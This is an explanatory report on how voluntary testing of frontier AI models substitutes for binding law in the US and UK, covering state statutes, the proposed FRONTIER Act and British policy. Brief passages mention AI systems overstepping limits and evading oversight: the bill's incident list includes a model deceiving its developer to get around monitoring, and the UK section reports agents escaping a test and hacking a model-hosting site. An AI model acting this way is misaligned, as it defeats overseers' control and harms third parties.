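# Voluntary AI evaluation in place of binding law in the United States and the United Kingdom

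## What voluntary evaluation is and how it came to stand in for law

Voluntary AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence models when no law requires it. The developer runs the tests or lets outsiders run them, and decides how much of the results to publish. In the United States and the United Kingdom, public assurance about the most capable models depends largely on these tests. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a law requiring developers to show that such models are safe before releasing them, although some US states now have laws that bind several of these developers.

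Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition often base it on the amount of computation used in training. Anyone who has to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough, such as a legislator or a hospital that wants to buy access, relies mostly on evidence that the seller produced or agreed to. That evidence may still be good, but the reader has to know how it was produced.

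### The terms

A *binding rule* is a legal duty that a public body or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. For example, the United States Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) chapter bars anyone from selling a new car that fails to meet federal safety standards.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a company makes publicly, to a government or to the public, without being legally required to. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to have both their own staff and outside experts test major new models. Unlike binding law, voluntary measures carry no penalties for a company that does nothing, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and often nobody has the job of checking whether companies comply.

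The other terms all concern a model's release, and one imaginary case can illustrate them all. Suppose a company has trained a new chatbot and worries that it might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

The company starts with an *evaluation*, which is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when a user pushes it. It might pay six biologists to spend a week trying to get usable laboratory instructions out of the chatbot, a deliberate attack of the sort testers call red-teaming. A *benchmark* is a cheaper kind of evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The new chatbot might get 81% on a set of 300 virology questions where last year's got 64%. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and quote. According to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*, a trade-press report, they have become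 the industry's main form of quality assurance in the absence of comprehensive regulation.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. For example, a filter might block any answer about culturing certain viruses. Biologists who test the model with the filter off learn what it knows, while testing with the filter on shows them what an ordinary user could get out of it. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the testers note whether the filter was on.

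If the biologists finish before the company releases the model to the public, their evaluation counts as a *pre-deployment test*. The company may also lend an early version to government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both test models by agreement with developers.

On launch day the company publishes a *system card*, a report describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It might run to a hundred pages and include the virology score. The company will probably also have a *safety framework*, its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, the company might promise to hold back any model that gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen until its safeguards prevent this.

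Finally, in an *audit*, an outside body checks whether a company's claims or practices meet a stated standard. An auditor would go through the company's records to see whether it had held back the models that its framework required it to hold back. Outsiders who run the virology questions themselves are not auditing, because they are examining the model rather than the company.

### The order for cars and the order for AI models

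In an ordinary regulated industry, such as car manufacturing, the law sets a standard, someone tests the product against it, and a regulator can refuse or recall a product that fails.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, writes the federal standards. In its standard on protecting people in a crash, NHTSA (2016) lays down the test. For cars under the later phases of the rule, testers drive the car head-on into a fixed rigid barrier at any speed up to 35 miles per hour, with a belted dummy in each front outer seat, and record what happens to the dummy. The standard fixes the pass mark as well. For the head, engineers take the acceleration $a$ of the dummy's head, in multiples of gravity, and compute a head injury criterion:

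$$\text{HIC} = \left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a\,dt\right]^{2.5}(t_2-t_1)$$

They do this for every interval from $t_1$ to $t_2$ of 15 milliseconds or less, with time in seconds, and the largest value must not exceed 700. A constant acceleration of 74 times gravity for the full 15 milliseconds would roughly reach the limit. The chest, neck and legs have their own limits. A carmaker that thinks 700 is too strict cannot use 900 instead.

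Carmakers test their own cars. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis 2021), a briefing for Congress, explains that the maker certifies its own product, without advance approval from NHTSA, and fixes a label to the driver's door jamb. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency then buys new cars from ordinary dealers, to get the same cars customers do, and sends them to independent laboratories for testing. If a car appears to fail, NHTSA opens an investigation. The maker can inspect the car and question the laboratory's staff, but NHTSA can order a recall if it concludes that the car falls short of the standard.

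Britain can block a car before it is sold, whereas the American system mostly acts afterwards. Under the British government's *Vehicle approval* rules, a manufacturer needs type approval to sell or register its vehicles in England, Scotland and Wales. This approval covers a whole type of vehicle rather than each car.

For a frontier model, the company fills nearly all of these roles. It chooses the test, the pass mark and the response to a fail. In the imaginary case, the company chose to test virology rather than, for example, breaking into computers. It decided that six biologists failing after a week was a good enough result. Had they succeeded, it would have decided whether to delay the launch, add another filter or rewrite the framework. No statute in either country sets a result at which a regulator may reject the model. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm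 Slaughter and May, observed that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the 2023 testing commitment did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them.

American carmakers also test their own cars, so self-testing doesn't explain the difference. But they can't choose the barrier, the speed or the limit of 700, and they know that somebody may buy one of their cars next month and repeat the crash test.

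The car system has many faults too. Canis reports that carmakers completed only 67% of recall repairs between 2010 and 2014, and that nearly 16 million potentially defective Takata airbags were still in cars more than five years after the recall began. A new standard can take many years to write. Car safety standards were also mostly voluntary for decades. Their main source was the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association whose recommendations some states wrote into their own rules. Congress passed a comprehensive law only in 1966, after highway deaths had risen.

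An NHTSA study that Canis cites credits the safety technologies covered by federal standards with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. That figure overstates the law's effect, because carmakers fitted some of the equipment before any rule required it. Electronic stability control, for example, was standard on one make in 1998 but became compulsory only from model year 2012. Seat belts are better evidence that the law saved lives. They account for more than half of the lives saved, and their effectiveness rose sharply after NHTSA required combined lap and shoulder belts in 1974.

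### Promises first, rules later

When governments took up frontier models in 2023, they lacked an established test and access to the product, both of which a car regulator has. The White House text described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", in effect acknowledging that nobody had an equivalent of a car crash test with a pass mark. Officials also could not buy an unreleased model the way a regulator can buy a car from a dealer. Unreleased models sat on the servers of a few firms, which promised in the same text to guard the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) as core intellectual property. Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* described US legislators that summer as still gathering information and not close to a national AI law.

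The two governments first sought promises from developers and access to their models. The White House collected commitments in July, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, and both countries set up institutes to test the models that developers agreed to share.

The Biden White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the step and said it must lead to binding regulations.

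The sentence about regulations coming into force gives no date and no plan in case they never do. It also records what the companies intended, which is weaker than a duty. An executive order imposed some requirements, but the next administration rescinded it. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note.

There was a reasonable case for starting with promises. Wang and colleagues argue that promises let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and that the same promise can work in countries with different legal systems. Another possible argument is that any test written into law in 2023 would have been something of a guess, and if AI standards took as long to revise as car standards do, a bad test could have stayed in force for years.

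A voluntary system also leaves a company free never to sign, to do half of what it promised, or to do something that no outsider can verify. Wang and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning company may struggle, because voluntary measures are less likely to shift markets and supply chains, and some safety measures need many firms to act together. They also warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

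Much of this disagreement depends on timing. In 2023, not knowing how to test AI systems was a good reason to delay a detailed standard, but that reason gets weaker as the tests improve. It was always a weaker reason to delay simpler duties, such as reporting honestly on any tests a company runs.

### Questions for a judge of the evidence

Someone judging a claim that a model is safe can work through five questions in order, because the answer to an early question often limits how much a good answer to a later one can prove.

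1. What does the law require? If a binding rule covers the point, a company that stays silent or misreports may face a penalty. If no rule does, the company was free to publish nothing, and the reader has to allow for whatever it chose to leave out.

2. What did the company promise? The exact wording counts here. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, the White House text applied them only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could release a lesser model without those tests and break no promise.

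3. What did the test measure? A score on virology questions measures knowledge of virology. Whether it also measures the power to help an amateur at a laboratory bench is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure.

4. Who measured it? The answer might be the developer, a contractor on the developer's payroll, or a government institute working with the developer's permission. A public body is not automatically independent either. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that staff at CAISSI, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office.

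5. What followed? A car that fails its crash test can end up in a recall. With a model, the thing to find out is whether the company delayed it, added safeguards or released it anyway, and whether anyone outside the company could have forced a different decision.

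## Establishing what the law requires in the United States

The United States has no federal statute regulating frontier AI, but some states have passed binding laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed one that also requires yearly outside audits. These laws also help people elsewhere, because when a company publishes a safety policy online to comply with California's law, a hospital in Ohio can read it too.

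### A federal duty to report, from 2023 to 2025

Some developers had a federal duty to report for just under fifteen months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The reports had to cover the company's training runs, its defenses against theft and sabotage, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests.

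Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model learns from. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about $6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is just over the line. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the order used a line a thousand times lower.

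A president can create a duty like this only by using a power that Congress has granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies for that purpose. The act was an awkward basis for regulating chatbots, and a company might have challenged its use in court. The order also required companies to report on their models but not to make them safe. A company that found its model could help an amateur make a pathogen had to tell Commerce but could still release the model.

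In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which he could do without Congress because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. In June 2026 he issued an order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that the order expressly rules out creating any mandatory license or preclearance.

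### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

After Biden's order ended, California's legislature used the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and amendments in March 2026 made it similar to California's act. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026.

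| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on the "large" ones | Mainly large frontier developers | Developers of frontier models |
| Thresholds | A model above $10^{26}$ training operations; "large" means over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | The same two thresholds | See the act |
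| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report incidents within 72 hours; register with a state office | Publish a safety framework; undergo an independent audit every year |
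| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | See the act |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027, with registration from November 2026 | See the act |

The Illinois law's thresholds, penalty and start date are best taken from the act itself. The state laws all require a published safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same requirement in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and treats it as an emerging consensus. Illinois added an annual independent audit, which Mondaq describes as the first such state requirement for frontier models.

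California's law lets large developers choose how to test their models for catastrophic risks. They must have a policy, follow it and be honest about it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. The law sets no standard test or threshold like the fixed barrier and the limit of 700 in a car crash test.

### How a company's own policy becomes enforceable

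Most large developers had safety frameworks before any state required one. SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. Publication puts the company's commitments on record, and the duty to comply makes them legally binding. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty, which the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

Suppose the imaginary chatbot company is a large developer, its biologists succeed, and it launches anyway, breaking its public promise about models that help amateurs make pathogens. Before 2026, critics could have complained, and a consumer protection agency might have tried to show that the promise deceived customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for the breach itself and has to prove only that the company did not follow its framework, not that the chatbot hurt anyone or is dangerous.

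The drawback is that the company writes the text that the state enforces. A prosecutor can more easily prove a breach of "We will not release the model" than of "we will consider appropriate mitigations," so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write the vaguer sentence. A company about to miss its own standard can also lower it, though California requires it to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see and criticize the change. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

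Breaches are also hard to detect. An attorney general who suspects one depends on what the company publishes, what it reports after an incident and what its employees disclose, so the whistleblower protections are important. An annual audit of the kind Illinois requires would provide another source of information. The $1 million fine is small too. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost them more.

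California legislators have also proposed rules on who should evaluate AI models. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and developers could have used the certificates as a defense in injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged companies to accept outside scrutiny but made it harder for injured people to win. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The legislature amended both bills, so anyone who sees a certificate or enrollment cited under either one should check the bill's current status.

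### Federal pressure on the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call both of these preemption. An executive order or an agency's opinion cannot preempt state law without authority from a statute.

Congress has rejected preemption of state AI laws more than once. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate vote shows how little support the moratorium had, but a senator could oppose a ten-year ban on state laws that included no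 federal rule to replace them and still favor a national standard.

Trump then turned to Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states", and California's Democratic governor criticized the order within hours.

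DeSantis was right about the order itself, which did not stop SB 53 from taking effect three weeks later. But a state may still change its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant, and Colorado may have done so. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over its 2024 AI Act, which was not a frontier law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notices, so the strength of the government's case remains untested. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the replacement and a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission to declare that laws like Colorado's old one are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

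On March 20, 2026, the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework asking Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Federal opposition can affect a state bill even when it has no legal force, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote HB 286. The bill used the same computing threshold as California's law, and its heaviest duties would have fallen on developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

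A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia says he withdrew it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), and he plans to bring it back in the coming session. The timing suggests that the letter was a major reason the bill failed, though bills also fail for local reasons. Republican voters still chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

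### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for a federal statute is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill was introduced and referred to committee on July 23, 2026, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte's office announced it the same day in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the introduction to June 2026, probably confusing the bill with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same sponsors released on June 4 and later split into separate bills.

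The June draft would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have required audits every six months for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The FRONTIER Act changed the thresholds and the audits.

It sorts developers by what they spend as well as what they earn. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* one has also, over the previous 36 months, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends large sums of investors' money before it sells much.

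#### Audits

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with its own framework. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

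The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines that phrase by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. In the simplest reading, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster carries an expected loss of $100 million, and it passes if its expected benefits are larger. Nobody can estimate such a probability with much confidence, and a popular product will have large benefits to weigh against the risk. The people harmed by a disaster may also not be the ones who benefit from the model.

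An applicant for an IVO license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and would get the license only if a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security found them adequate. Private bodies would therefore set the standards, subject to official approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This exception would give an IVO a good reason to report problems. An IVO would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. For the annual audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer chooses its auditor and may pay it.

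Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers are wrestling with the same conflict of interest. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said at the same event that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. His objection has some force if the framework being audited each year is vague. The bill partly addresses this by having the Under Secretary issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

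#### Incident reports

All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

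California's list is similar but narrower in one respect. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report that hackers had copied its model even if nobody had yet been harmed. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

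The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce those penalties alongside the federal government.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is the bill's closest equivalent to a car recall. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

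A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

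The power is temporary, and the government has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas the approval systems some people want for AI would require the developer to show that it is safe before release. The clause would also limit the government, because no federal body could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis.

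#### Preemption

As introduced, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would exempt laws of general application, rules on how people deploy and use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. A state might still argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", since the law would already be in force when the federal act passed.

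On November 19 Trahan released a revised summary that replaces this with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by November 29. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

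Courts would have trouble applying a federal floor when a state law is stricter in one way and laxer in another. New York's 72-hour deadline may be tighter than the federal one, while its list of reportable incidents may be shorter. If a judge compares the laws clause by clause, New York's deadline could stay in force without its list. If she compares them as wholes, someone has to decide whether the tighter deadline makes up for the shorter list.

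#### Dates and thresholds

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so even a law signed in early 2027 would have little effect until 2028. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with half the computation, that model could fall below the computation threshold.

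### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities from January 2027 at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress.

Trump remains president and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, which is 290 in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. The floor version of the FRONTIER Act may please Democrats and states with strong laws, but it gives up much of the uniformity that the industry and the White House want.

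The current bill has little time left to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of his AI package might reach the House floor as one bill in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

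Other proposals include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. Senator Mark Warner proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

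The year-end defense bill is the other place to look, because Congress passes one every year and members try to attach unrelated measures to it. In November 2026, the AI provisions lawmakers were pressing to add concerned exports of advanced chips to China and had the support of both parties' leaders in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Those provisions would not require any developer to test a model. The final text is still worth checking for preemption, which lawmakers tried and failed to add the year before.

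Speakers at the Washington panel on December 1 doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would come soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect the president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia's bill is due to return in Utah.

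### One developer under each set of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The company earned $600 million last year. Over the past three years, it earned $1.1 billion and spent $2.5 billion on AI development. It plans to release the model in February 2027.

A company that exceeds both the computing threshold and the $500 million threshold is a large frontier developer in California. It must publish a framework and follow it. By the day it launches a model, it must also publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. New York applies the same two thresholds and also requires the company to register. If the company discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on March 1 that qualifies in both states, it should report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on March 4 and to California by March 16. In Illinois, once the act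 applies to the company, it must arrange an independent audit every year. It has no obligations under a frontier law in Utah, because HB 286 failed.

No federal frontier AI statute requires a developer to test its model or report on it. The developer may choose whether to offer the government early access.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, the company would fall in the large tier but not the very large one. It would have to publish a framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit, but no IVO would judge whether the framework was adequate. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost it up to $30 million, or 5% of the previous year's revenue, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

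The result would be different if the company had spent only $700 million on AI development over those three years. California would still treat it as large because the state's test is based on revenue, but the federal bill would not, because the company's spending would fall below the $1 billion threshold. The bill would still require a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or an audit. If the July preemption clause displaced SB 53, the company could stop following its framework, and no federal rule would replace the California requirement. Under the November revision, California's stricter requirement should survive.

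## Establishing what the law requires in the United Kingdom

Britain has no frontier AI law at any level of government. British law, unlike California's, does not require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and no regulator has a clear power to hold back a model that does badly in a safety test. Older laws apply to many uses of AI, and AISI tests models when developers let it. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of November 2026.

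### Five principles for existing regulators

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach in a white paper, the kind of document in which a British government explains a policy before it legislates. It proposed neither an AI law nor an AI regulator. Instead, the regulators already in charge of medicine, finance, broadcasting and so on would apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

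- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people can find out when and how a system makes decisions
- fairness
- accountability and governance, so that somebody answers for the system
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a decision that harms them

The idea was that a medicines regulator would understand software that reads X-rays better than a new AI agency would. Lord Harper, who sat in that government, still defended the approach in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

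The principles were "non-statutory": Parliament had not put them into an act, so a regulator that ignored them broke no law. Ministers could complain, and in February 2024 they asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI, but there was no legal duty for a court to enforce. The government expected to add a duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but Parliament has not created one. It would have required regulators to consider the principles and show that they had done so, but not to follow them.

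The principles also gave regulators no new powers, so a regulator that followed them could still do only what its own legislation allowed. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specializes in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Dividing responsibility by use works reasonably well for software that screens job applicants, but an unreleased frontier model has no particular use, so it doesn't clearly fall under any of the 13 regulators.

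### The promised frontier bill

In February 2024, the Sunak government said in its reply to comments on the white paper that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding requirements eventually, but that it wanted to understand the risks first.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, ministers said they would seek to legislate for those developers, but they listed no AI bill. In a later response to a Commons committee, they agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

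The consultation was delayed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness reported rumors of a delay into the new year. The witness also expected a very narrow bill, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would exclude systems already in use. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, first to align with the Trump administration and then to write a broader one that would also cover copyright.

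By July 2025 ministers were talking less about developers. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", such as when a bank or hospital uses a system, rather than when a company builds it. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, took the same position in April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Both answers left room for separate rules on frontier models, since they covered only "most" or "the vast majority" of systems.

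Backbenchers can propose their own laws, called private members' bills, but these rarely pass without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced one in 2023 that would have created an AI authority to coordinate the regulators and look for gaps between them. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. Holmes (2026) argued in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that Britain could no longer accept a "wait and see, voluntary" approach.

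Pressure grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On September 4, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On September 7, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament what the government was doing: providing new money for biosecurity and incident response, issuing security guidance, and pursuing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make organizations that run critical services manage cyber threats better. He did not list a frontier AI bill.

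A week later, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Narayan's public position then varied considerably. In a September 23 letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. In an October 12 speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

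The measures announced with that speech were modest. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) committed the government to "explore" strengthening the cyber bill to deal with loss of control over AI systems, and to look at how organizations might report near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described amendments to the bill as settled, which goes further than the official wording. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

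In November 2026 the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, but those calling for "an AI bill" want different things. The human rights committee worries most about sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition, and its bill would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others by risk. Holmes wants a broad bill built on principles. The business committee's version would do more for someone who wants to see a developer's test results before a model is released.

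### Existing law and a model that can hack

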